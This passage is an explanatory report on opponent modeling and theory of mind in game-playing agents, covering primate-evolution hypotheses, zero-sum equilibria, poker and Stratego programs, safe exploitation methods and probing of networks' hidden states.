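# Whether competition leads trained agents to model other agents' minds

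## What it means for an agent to model its opponent

Opponent modeling means estimating another player's strategy, goals or hidden information from its behavior, and using that estimate to choose one's own actions. When the other player is a teammate, researchers call this partner modeling. Both overlap with theory of mind, the psychologists' term for attributing unobservable states such as goals, knowledge and beliefs to another agent in order to predict or influence what it does. For example, a poker player who notices that a rival bluffs more after a bad loss, and starts calling more often, is modeling an opponent. A chess program that would play the same move against anyone does no opponent modeling.

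Engineers can build a model of the opponent into a program, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the methods. An agent trained only to win might also form such a model without being designed to. Computer scientists took from primate research the question of whether competition brings this about, and whether cooperation does so equally well.

### Competition, cooperation and the evolution of mind-reading

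Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with physical problems such as finding food, remembering safe places and noticing danger. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, describes how a few researchers challenged this view. Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs, saw that they had a rich social life but little technical skill, and proposed in 1966 that group living might produce intelligence rather than result from it. Ten years later, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that other monkeys were the only thing in a monkey's natural environment as hard to deal with as the laboratory puzzles monkeys solve. In 1988, Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected these papers in the book *Machiavellian Intelligence*.

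*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) uses simulated agents to test the competitive version of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that selection favors social cognition because it lets individuals deceive and manipulate others in their group. Some comparative data fit this hypothesis. According to the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around*, the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) predicts how often observers see deception across primate species, while the size of the rest of the brain predicts it much less well.

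Byrne, who helped name the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, applies it to friendship, reconciliation and alliances as much as to deceit. On his account, it does not require mind-reading. An animal can manage most primate politics if it recognizes individuals, knows their ranks and remembers who helped whom, and fast learning from lucky coincidences explains most recorded deceptions. The hypothesis also fails to predict which species do read minds. The best evidence of mind-reading comes from great apes and some crows and parrots, but great apes live in groups no larger than those of many monkeys, and crows and parrots mostly live in pairs. Artificial agents in experiments may also succeed against rivals through memory and habit rather than by modeling their minds.

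Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello's Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis attributes the large brains of other primates to competition, but the distinctively human kind of intelligence to collaboration, communication and teaching. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that monkeys and apes also live in cooperative groups, chiefly for protection against predators, and that a hypothesis made for a single species is special pleading. Verbrugge (2009), in *Logic and Social Cognition*, suggests that the need to reason about what others think that one thinks came from negotiation, which mixes cooperation and competition because interests partly agree and partly conflict.

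*The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) treats the Machiavellian and Vygotskian hypotheses as two ends of a single continuum. They emphasize how uncertain an animal is about its companions, and whether reducing that uncertainty is worth the time and energy. In one species of paper wasp, queens share nests and compete for resources, and the wasps recognize each other's faces. A closely related species, whose females nest alone, never evolved this ability.

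Experiments on living animals have trouble separating these accounts. According to *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions*, chimpanzees track what others see and know when they compete for food and mostly fail to do so in cooperative tasks, but researchers have rarely given them two tasks that differ only in whether they are competitive or cooperative. With artificial agents, a researcher can keep the game the same and change only the rewards. In a related test using simulated evolution, *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) found that cooperative dilemmas can also start a Machiavellian arms race.

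### How agents learn by playing

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Many methods estimate a quantity called Q, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and plays on from there.

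The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The network's internal activity is called its hidden state. A recurrent network carries part of that activity from one step to the next as memory, which can include a record of the opponent's earlier actions. Researchers look for such a record with probes, small classifiers that predict some fact about the opponent from the hidden state.

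In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026), two agents race for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each piece of food is worth one point, which the agents split if they arrive together. Each agent sees only a short distance, so it can't observe what matters most, which is the piece of food its rival is heading for. The learning agent played 30,000 games against a single scripted rival that goes for the nearest food but turns away when it estimates that the learner is closer.

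A learner's training pool is the set of other agents it meets in training. Here the pool held a single script. In self-play, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. During training, *ToM2Vec* (2026) pairs a language model with partners that start from the same base model. It then tests the model with partners from other model families, because success with its own copies may not carry over to unfamiliar partners.

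Games differ in how the players' rewards relate:

- In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is an example.
- In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own, and raise a shared score by giving each other hints.
- In a mixed-motive game interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two firms negotiating a contract each want the better terms, and both lose if the talks collapse.

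### Six things that "modeling" can mean

Claims that an agent "models its opponent" cover very different abilities, which a single poker hand can illustrate. Two players are in the last round of betting with 100 chips in the pot, and the opponent bets another 100. The agent holds a pair of tens, which beats the hands people bluff with and loses to the hands people normally bet on. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200, so it is profitable on average if the chance of a bluff is above one third. The agent could be doing any of the following, listed from weakest to strongest.

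1. *Reacting to the last move.* In training, large bets usually came with strong hands, so the agent folds to this one, as it would to the same bet from anybody.
2. *Predicting the next move.* The agent considers a raise. This opponent has folded to four of the last ten raises, and the agent takes 40% as its forecast. The forecast is a frequency, with no account of why the opponent folds.
3. *Inferring hidden information.* From the betting in earlier rounds the agent estimates which cards the opponent holds, and finds that a failed attempt at a flush is quite likely.
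4. *Inferring the strategy type or goal.* Over many hands this opponent has bluffed far more than most players do. That estimate outlives the hand: it still helps after the next deal, when everything about the old cards is worthless.
5. *Representing beliefs.* The opponent holds a pair of eights and wrongly believes it to be the best hand. The cards are weak, but the bet is no bluff, and a raise is now better than a call, because a player who feels sure of winning will pay it where a bluffer would fold.
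6. *Representing beliefs about oneself.* The agent has folded to two large bets this evening. The opponent now takes it for a player who gives in to pressure, which makes a bluff more likely. The agent can call for that reason, or keep folding small pots to feed the belief until a big one comes.

Recursion depth is a separate scale that counts the levels of "I think that you think". At depth 0, an agent tracks only what the other agent does. "She thinks I will fold" is depth 1 because it attributes one belief, and "she thinks I think she never bluffs" is depth 2. Verbrugge's general rule is that reasoning at depth k + 1 models reasoning at depth k.

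These abilities also support each other. Verbrugge describes a lecture in which three children, whom she calls Ann, Bob and Carol, each received one of three cards, red, white and blue, and saw only their own. Ann asked Bob whether he had the red card. Bob inferred from her question that she didn't know who had it, so she couldn't be holding it herself. Since he held blue, he knew before answering that Ann had white and Carol had red.

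Psychologists disagree about how people model one another. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) contrasts "theory-theory", the view that people hold something like a scientific theory of how others behave, with "simulation theory", the view that they run their own reasoning from the other person's position. Self-play makes simulation unusually easy because the opponent is a copy of the agent. The agent can predict almost correctly what the opponent will do by working out what it would do in the same position, though this may not work against other opponents.

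Winning does not show which of the six is at work. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, demonstrate this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek in which one side wins by matching the other's choice and the other by avoiding it. The opponents come from an existing software package, tomsup, and update their beliefs by explicit rules, so the researchers can see at each round what the opponent expects the language model to do. After further training on good moves, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from losing 13.5 points a match to winning 2.3 when it played seeker against an opponent that reasons at depth 2. A version that also learned to write out its strategy improved too. Yet when the researchers asked that version to report the opponent's belief about it, its mean squared error was 0.016, worse than the 0.011 from always guessing one half. The model played better without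 tracking beliefs better, though the numbers are rough because the test covered only six short histories.

*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related distinction between literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting to their behavior. It argues that most theory of mind tests of language models measure only prediction.

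### What it is worth to know the other player

Modeling costs effort, so it matters how much an agent could gain from it. Let z stand for the other player's hidden trait: its cards, say, or its strategy type. Let Q(a, z) be the reward that the agent can expect from action a when the trait is z. The value of knowing the other agent is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a Q(a,z)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_z\left[Q(a,z)\right]$$

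where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over the possible traits, weighted by how likely each is. In the first term somebody tells the agent z before it acts, and it picks the best action each time. In the second it must settle on one action for all cases. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information.

Suppose the opponent who bet 100 chips in the earlier example is one of two types, equally likely given the bet. One type's bets in this situation are bluffs 60% of the time, and the other's are bluffs 10% of the time. Calling earns 80 chips on average against the frequent bluffer and loses 70 against the rare one, while folding earns 0 against both. An agent that doesn't know the type should call, for an average of 5. An agent that knows the type calls the frequent bluffer and folds to the rare one, for an average of 40, so V is 35 chips. V would be larger, at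 65, if the agent could see the cards themselves, because it would win 200 in the 35% of cases that are bluffs and fold otherwise, for an average of 70.

V is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it hears. It is zero exactly when some single action is best, or tied for best, whatever the trait turns out to be. For example, if the two types instead bluff 40% and 60% of the time, they still play quite differently, but calling is right against both, so the agent gains nothing by knowing which type it faces. V is also zero when the agent already knows z.

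In long games, a has to stand for a whole plan of play. If the plans can adapt to what the opponent does, the uninformed agent can discover z along the way, and V measures only the payoff lost in discovering it. If the plans are fixed in advance, V measures all the payoff that modeling the opponent could add. So when plans can adapt, V can be small even if the agent does a great deal of modeling.

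In the food race, V depends on the conditions. Petran and Edelkamp gave their agent a separate module that predicts which food the rival is heading for. On a map with scattered food and poor visibility, it collected 0.64 more pieces per game than an agent without the module, where an even split would be 3.5 each. Against a rival that goes for the food nearest the agent, the gain was 0.12, with a spread across training runs three times that size. The rival's target depended on the agent's own position, which the agent already knew. On a map crowded with food, the gain was at most 0.23 wherever the agent without the module trained successfully, because losing one piece matters little when another is nearby.

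Petran and Edelkamp also blanked out the module's prediction after training. When both agents had learned well, the advantage mostly disappeared, so the agent had been using the prediction, though blanking an input also disrupts a network in other ways. When the plain agent had trained badly, much of the advantage remained. In those conditions the module had made learning steadier, so a higher score was not evidence that the agent used knowledge of its rival.

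V is an upper bound, and a real agent's gain can be negative because its estimate of z may be wrong. In the poker hand, an agent that guesses the opponent's type and acts on the guess must be right more than 53% of the time to beat one that always calls. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) derives the general threshold for an agent that acts on beliefs about its teammates. If the agent gains 1 by acting on a correct belief and loses L by acting on a wrong one, acting on its beliefs helps only if they are right more than L / (1 + L) of the time. This threshold rises with L, from one half when L is 1 to three quarters when L is 3.

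To get the full possible gain from modeling its opponent, an agent has to infer the opponent's beliefs accurately. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a much stronger language model from OpenAI, the opponent's true belief before each choice. The share of its choices that matched the best response, the action that earns the most against what the opponent is likely to do, rose from 66.7% to 96.3% over 54 decisions. Asking the model to write down its own estimate of that belief from the history of play did not reliably improve its forecasts.

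## Why zero-sum games can be won without modeling the opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can work out in advance a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and then needs no information about the opponent. The strongest programs for poker and the board game Stratego look for such strategies, and they have beaten some of the best human players without estimating how those individuals play. An agent's success in pure competition is therefore weak evidence that it models its opponents.

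### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In games with hidden information, a good player has to be unpredictable, so a strategy usually assigns probabilities to actions. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the safest strategy is to play each option with probability one third. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average payoff when she plays the mixed strategy $x$ and her opponent plays $y$. The opponent's average payoff is $-u(x,y)$.

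Suppose the first player has to announce x, and her opponent then picks the reply that is worst for her. The most she can secure is $\max_x \min_y u(x,y)$. If the opponent has to announce y instead, she picks her best reply and gets $\min_y \max_x u(x,y)$. That can't be less, because she now knows more when she chooses. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the two amounts are equal in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

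$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v. One player has a strategy, possibly randomized, that guarantees her an expected payoff of at least v, and her opponent has one that holds her to at most v. Her guarantee holds even if her opponent knows her strategy, and she doesn't need to model him to secure it.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only her own. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, prove that in zero-sum games each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees the game's value $v$ whatever the opponent plays. Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium. The opponent can't gain by switching from $y^*$, so $x^*$ earns the first player at least $u(x^*,y^*)$ against every reply. She can't gain by switching from $x^*$, so $y^*$ holds her to at most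 $u(x^*,y^*)$. Therefore $u(x^*,y^*)$ equals $v$.

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but the players don't need to have the same one in mind. Let $(x', y')$ be another equilibrium. If the first player uses $x^*$ and her opponent uses $y'$, then $x^*$ guarantees her at least v and $y'$ limits her to at most v. The payoff is exactly v, and neither player can gain by switching, so $(x^*, y')$ is also an equilibrium. The equilibria are therefore called interchangeable, and an agent can compute any one of them alone and play its half. Common-payoff games generally lack this property. Driving on the left works if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right, but two drivers who follow different equilibria crash.

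The exploitability of a strategy measures how far it falls short of this guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it as the amount that a perfect counter-strategy wins beyond the value of the game. For the first player this is

$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y)$$

An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of one chip, "always rock" has exploitability 1, because paper beats it every time. But low exploitability only protects against the worst case. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy breaks even, while a player who has noticed the habit wins every round.

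### A poker game with three cards

Real poker has billions of card combinations. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn cut the deck to a jack, a queen and a king so that he could find every optimal strategy by hand. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player can bet one more chip or pass. If she bets, the second player either calls, by matching the chip, or folds and loses the chip already in the pot. If she passes, the second player can bet, and then she has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

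The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies. In one of them, she always bets the king, bets the jack one time in three as a bluff, and never bets the queen. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. He calls a bet with the queen one time in three, and after a pass he bluffs with the jack one time in three. The value of the game is −1/18, meaning the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

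Suppose the second player holds the queen and sees a bet. The first player has the jack or the king, each equally likely from the deal. She bets the king every time and the jack a third of the time, so the probability that she holds the king is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

If he calls, he wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 chips three quarters of the time, an average loss of 1. Folding also loses 1, so the two choices are equally good for him, but he still has to mix them in the right proportion. If he always folded, she could bluff with every jack, and if he always called, she would stop bluffing. Calling one time in three makes her average loss with the jack the same whether she bluffs or passes, so she has nothing to gain by changing her bluffing rate.

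Now suppose the real opponent is reckless and bets every jack. A bet then means a jack or a king with equal probability, so calling yields 0 on average, while folding still yields −1. A second player who has noticed the bluffing calls every time, while one who sticks to the equilibrium still calls only one time in three. The table gives the second player's average winnings per hand, assuming he plays his equilibrium strategy with the other two cards.

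| How the second player treats a bet when he holds the queen | Against the equilibrium opponent | Against the opponent who bets every jack | Against the best counter-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls one time in three (equilibrium) | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Calls every time | 1/18 | 5/18 | −1/18 |

The player can win five times as much from the reckless bluffer by modeling her. If his model is wrong, or if she notices and stops bluffing, he loses a game he would otherwise have won.

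To play the queen sensibly, the second player has to consider what a bet implies about the hidden card. The estimate of 3/4 follows from the deal and the equilibrium betting frequencies, so it is the same for every opponent. It is wrong against the reckless bluffer, where the true probability is 1/2, but the second player's guarantee of 1/18 still holds. In this game, then, inferring hidden information is part of playing well, while inferring the opponent's strategy type is optional. An agent that trains against copies of itself has even less reason to learn to infer strategy types. Once the copies play close to equilibrium, the agent no longer meets opponents who bluff too often, so it gets no reward for detecting them.

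A player using an equilibrium strategy also profits from some mistakes without detecting them. A second player who calls a bet with the jack always loses, because the jack is the lowest card. Against somebody who always makes this call, the first player's average rises from −1/18 to 1/9 although she plays as before. Game theorists call such a move dominated, meaning that another move does at least as well in every situation. Bluffing too often with the jack isn't dominated, and the equilibrium strategy earns nothing extra from it.

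### How poker programs find an equilibrium

Most strong poker programs use some form of counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays both sides of the game many times. At every decision point, which consists of a player's own cards and the betting so far, it records a regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the program's current mixture of actions. It weights the regret by the probability that the deal and the other player's choices lead to this point. The weighting is called "counterfactual" because it assumes that the player herself was trying to get there. In the next round of self-play, the program chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret.

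In the three-card game, suppose both players start by choosing every action with probability one half. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet gets 0 from calling and −1 from folding, so his mixture yields −1/2. Calling therefore has a regret of +1/2, and in the next round he calls every time. The first player now loses 2 chips when she bluffs with the jack, but only 1 when she passes and then folds. As her regret for not passing grows, she bluffs less, and eventually calling with the queen becomes the mistake. The strategies keep swinging from round to round, but their average approaches an equilibrium in which the second player calls with the queen one time in three. The calculation uses no information about any real opponent.

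In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used a version of this method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect counter-strategy to their program, Cepheus, wins less than a thousandth of a big blind (one of the forced bets that start each hand) per hand.

Players choose their own bet sizes in no-limit hold'em, so the game is too large for a program to compute the whole strategy in detail beforehand. The program can instead work out the details of a situation when it comes up, as chess programs do, but hidden information makes this difficult. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player picks scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each, and scissors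 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three options have an expected value of zero, so a program that looks one move ahead and fills in the equilibrium values has no reason to choose this mix over always playing rock. The value of a move in a game with hidden information depends on how often the player would have made it in other situations, whereas a chess position has the same value however likely the player was to enter it.

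Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, did its detailed calculation late in each hand. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), it played the first half of each hand from a strategy computed in advance and stored as a table, then repeatedly solved the rest of the hand in real time. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) adds that the solving began at the third of the four betting rounds and was repeated after every later bet by the opponent. In January 2017, Libratus defeated four top human specialists.

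ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, takes a different approach, which they explain with an imaginary referee. Each player is dealt one of 52 cards, which only the referee sees. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee then picks an action for her using the probabilities she announced for the card she really has. No player has private information, and since everyone hears the announcement, everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card in each hand. This game is strategically the same as the original, provided that all players' strategies are common knowledge.

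Brown and colleagues call the resulting list of probabilities, together with the public events so far, a public belief state. With 52 cards and two players, the list has 104 probabilities. In the three-card game, an onlooker who knows the equilibrium strategies and sees the first player bet would give her a 3/4 chance of holding the king and a 1/4 chance of holding the jack. He would give the second player a 3/8 chance of holding the jack, 1/2 the queen and 1/8 the king. ReBeL learns through self-play to estimate the value of such states, and uses those estimates to search a few moves ahead.

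The beliefs in a public belief state are about cards, and are calculated as if everyone plays as the program would. Human opponents don't reveal the probabilities with which they choose their actions, but Brown and colleagues show how ReBeL can play people without knowing them. They prove that the method approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL defeated a top professional while using less expert knowledge about poker than earlier programs.

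### Stratego, where there are too many possibilities to list

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a board and then tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent sees where a piece stands but learns its rank only when it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the more than 10³³ possible arrangements with the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. No player can keep a separate probability for each Stratego arrangement.

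*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that used no search and no explicit estimate of the hidden pieces. Its neural network received the board, the public information about each piece and the last 40 moves, and learned to choose moves by playing against itself.

Plain self-play often fails in such games. An agent can treat other players as part of its environment only as long as their strategies stay fixed, as Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains, and in self-play both sides change at once. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the learners chase each other in circles. The method of Perolat and colleagues, Regularized Nash Dynamics, stops the chase in three steps:

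1. It picks a reference strategy and changes the rewards. A player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and her opponent receives that amount.
2. Both players learn in this modified game, shifting probability toward actions that do better than average. The penalty guarantees that they settle down at a single point.
3. That point becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

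Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. The first reference strategy chose heads 99.9% of the time. In the first round, one player settled at 89.6% heads and the other at 26.3%. Over further rounds, both players approached the equilibrium of choosing heads half the time.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues consider this result weaker than it looks. By 2022 most strong players had left the site, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to search for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Nobody knows how far its strategy is from equilibrium, because measuring exploitability requires a perfect counter-strategy, which nobody can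 compute for a game of this size.

Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2025 and described further in 2026, is much stronger and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It has three main parts. A policy-value network, trained by self-play, outputs probabilities for each move and a forecast of the result. A separate belief network predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. It was trained on the program's self-play games, in which the true types are available. A search procedure improves on the policy-value network's choice during play. It samples arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network, plays out each candidate move with the policy-value network moving for both sides, and shifts some probability toward the moves that did best.

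The belief network's predictions depend on what has happened in the current game and on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. They don't change if the opponent has made the same odd choice in ten previous games. Sokota and colleagues tried to make the network robust to unfamiliar positions by randomly switching off parts of it during training, but they gave it no information about who is playing.

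In the main test, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for wins and draws. They also told him that the program would not adapt to his play from one game to the next, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4.

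Ataraxos had no mechanism for learning about individual opponents. Players still found its pieces unusually hard to read, and they felt that it was uncannily lucky and that opponents did what it wanted. People might easily mistake this for insight into the opponent.

Sokota and colleagues also measured how much each part contributes, using Elo ratings against a fixed reference opponent. A 100-point difference corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

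| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search, with beliefs that assume a randomly moving opponent | 2148 |
| Search, with the learned belief network | 2218 |
| Search with learned beliefs, but free to move far from the network's own strategy | 1733 |

Good beliefs about the hidden pieces added about 70 points, though the two versions' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The program had most of its strength without explicit beliefs. In Barrage, a faster variant with 8 pieces per player, the policy-value network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. In a second series, the version with search beat him by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent. The network may have formed some estimate of the hidden pieces internally, which can't be determined from a win record.

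The collapse to 1733 is also relevant to opponent modeling. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search near the network's own strategy, the search found moves that work very well against the network and badly against others. It had in effect optimized against a precise model of one opponent, but the reference opponent was a different player.

The same design also works in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where it achieved record scores.

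### Winning more than the guarantee

Equilibrium play gives up the extra winnings available to a player who notices an opponent's flaws. Those winnings are hard to collect because observations come slowly. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, studied the three-card game from the first player's side. Their program explored at first, estimated how often its opponent bluffs with the jack and calls with the queen, and then switched to the best response to these estimates. It needed about 200 hands to get close to the maximum against a typical opponent, and several hundred against most others, even though two numbers describe the opponent's whole strategy. The program could still beat equilibrium play by settling for less than the maximum, and switching after about 50 hands worked well against all the opponents.

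All the equilibrium strategies guarantee the first player the same amount, but Hoehn and colleagues also found that she learned more about her opponent from those in which she bet the king more than 70% of the time. A player can therefore learn about her opponent during the first phase at no risk.

The riskier step is acting on what the player has learned. A best response to an inaccurate model can lose heavily, and an opponent could deliberately create a false impression. The standard compromise is the restricted Nash response, which *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* and later work describe as the solution of a modified game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) gives the construction. The opponent must follow the strategy that the model predicts with probability p, and otherwise plays freely and as well as possible. Only the opponent knows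 which of the two applies. At p = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is the best response to the model.

In the three-card example, suppose the model predicts that the opponent bets every jack. As long as p is below one third, the solution is still to call one time in three, because the free version of the opponent can bluff less and bring the overall rate back to one bluff in three jacks. When p is above one third, the free version can no longer compensate, and the solution switches to calling every time. In larger games, with many decisions, the change is more gradual, and partly trusting the model can win much of the extra money while adding little exploitability. Li and Huang give an example from Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Against one strongly flawed opponent, the restricted response at p = 0.5 gained 46% of the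 extra winnings of a full best response, with only 6% of its exploitability.

Li and Huang turn this into a method that learns while it plays. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only if statistical uncertainty can't explain it, and even then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. It computes restricted responses to this cautious model for several values of p. Before using a response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect counter-strategy could win against it, and rejects the response if that exceeds a preset limit. A bad model can reduce the program's extra winnings, but its average loss stays within the limit whatever the opponent does.

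Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, the steady gain of Li and Huang's method was 6.2 times that of a simpler rule that waits for strong evidence before exploiting an opponent. A program that used the same estimates but mixed equilibrium play with a full best response had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's method. In larger games, short matches often gave their method too little evidence to act on.

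These safety calculations must start from an equilibrium strategy, usually an exact one. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that programs for no-limit hold'em have only approximations. They propose to guarantee the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy instead of the true value of the game. An agent can also learn the whole behavior through training. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports an agent that learned to exploit several types of flawed player in the three-card game and in Leduc hold'em, and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies.

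### Games with three or more players

The equilibrium guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. In one three-player zero-sum game, each person chooses heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, she pays each of them a chip, and otherwise nobody pays. "Everyone plays heads" and "everyone plays tails" are both equilibria, since anybody who switches alone has to pay 2 chips. But a player who sticks to heads when the other two play tails loses 2 chips every round, even though each of the three is playing her part in one of these equilibria. Choosing at random doesn't protect her either, because she loses 1 chip per round on average if the other two always agree. To do well, she has to predict what they will do.

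Three-player poker has a similar problem. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, analyzed the three-card game with a third player and a fourth card added. They found equilibria in which one player can shift winnings from a second player to a third without leaving equilibrium. A player's winnings can therefore depend on an opponent's choice that does not reduce the opponent's own winnings.

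The computational guarantees also don't extend beyond two players. In *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, Abou Risk and Szafron applied regret minimization to three-player limit hold'em and produced competitive programs, although nobody had proved that the method would converge there.

In 2019, Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and colleagues explain that it prepared several complete strategies in advance. During play it searched a limited number of moves ahead, and assumed that from there on every player could choose which of these strategies to follow. This made its choices robust to opponents who change their style, but Pluribus didn't estimate which style a particular opponent had. Equilibrium methods seem to work well in multiplayer poker, even though they lack the guarantee against losing on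 average that they have in two-player zero-sum games. They may do worse where players depend on allies, as in the seven-player game Diplomacy.

Opponent modeling can also be more useful in games with more than two players, because playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) built a program for three-player Kuhn poker that estimates its opponents' strategies from repeated play. It significantly outperformed a wide variety of real opponents as well as exact equilibrium strategies.

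## Information that can be read out of a network and information it uses

To find out whether a network such as Ataraxos's forms an estimate of its opponent, researchers have to examine the hidden state. They can use probes to recover facts from it, or use a causal intervention, changing the hidden state to test whether the network's behavior changes as predicted. The two methods often give different results, because networks carry much information that has no effect on their behavior.

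### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a poker agent's hidden state contains the opponent's type, frequent bluffer or rare bluffer. She proceeds as follows:

1. She lets the trained agent play many hands against opponents of both types, and doesn't train it any further.
2. At a fixed moment in each hand, say just before the agent responds to a bet, she records the hidden state, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Next to it she writes the opponent's true type.
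3. She sets some of the hands aside and fits a classifier to the rest.
4. She measures how often the classifier names the right type on the hands she set aside.

The usual classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The list of weights is $w$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the probe by choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat p$ is high for frequent bluffers and low for infrequent ones. The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving $h$ in that direction raises $\hat p$. Networks process their input in successive stages called layers, so researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer to see where the information appears.

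High accuracy on held-out hands shows that the opponent's type can be read from a weighted sum of the hidden state, but not that the network computed the type or that any later layer uses it.

### How an accurate probe can mislead

A hidden state depends on everything the network has observed, so a probe may only recover the observations. If the opponent bluffed in six of the last ten hands and the agent's memory keeps those results, a probe can add them up even if the agent never does. An input baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained directly on the observations, checks for this. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, ran this check on language models that played simple games against opponents with fixed habits. The baseline came close to the hidden-state probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more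 than counting. It stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type and the game's Nash equilibrium, which no weighted sum of the observations reveals, so the network had done some of the inference for those two facts itself.

An untrained network provides a second baseline, because even random weights mix the input in ways that a probe can exploit. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) probed a trained network for the contents of each square on a chessboard and got 99.6% right. The same probe was 74.7% accurate on a network with random weights.

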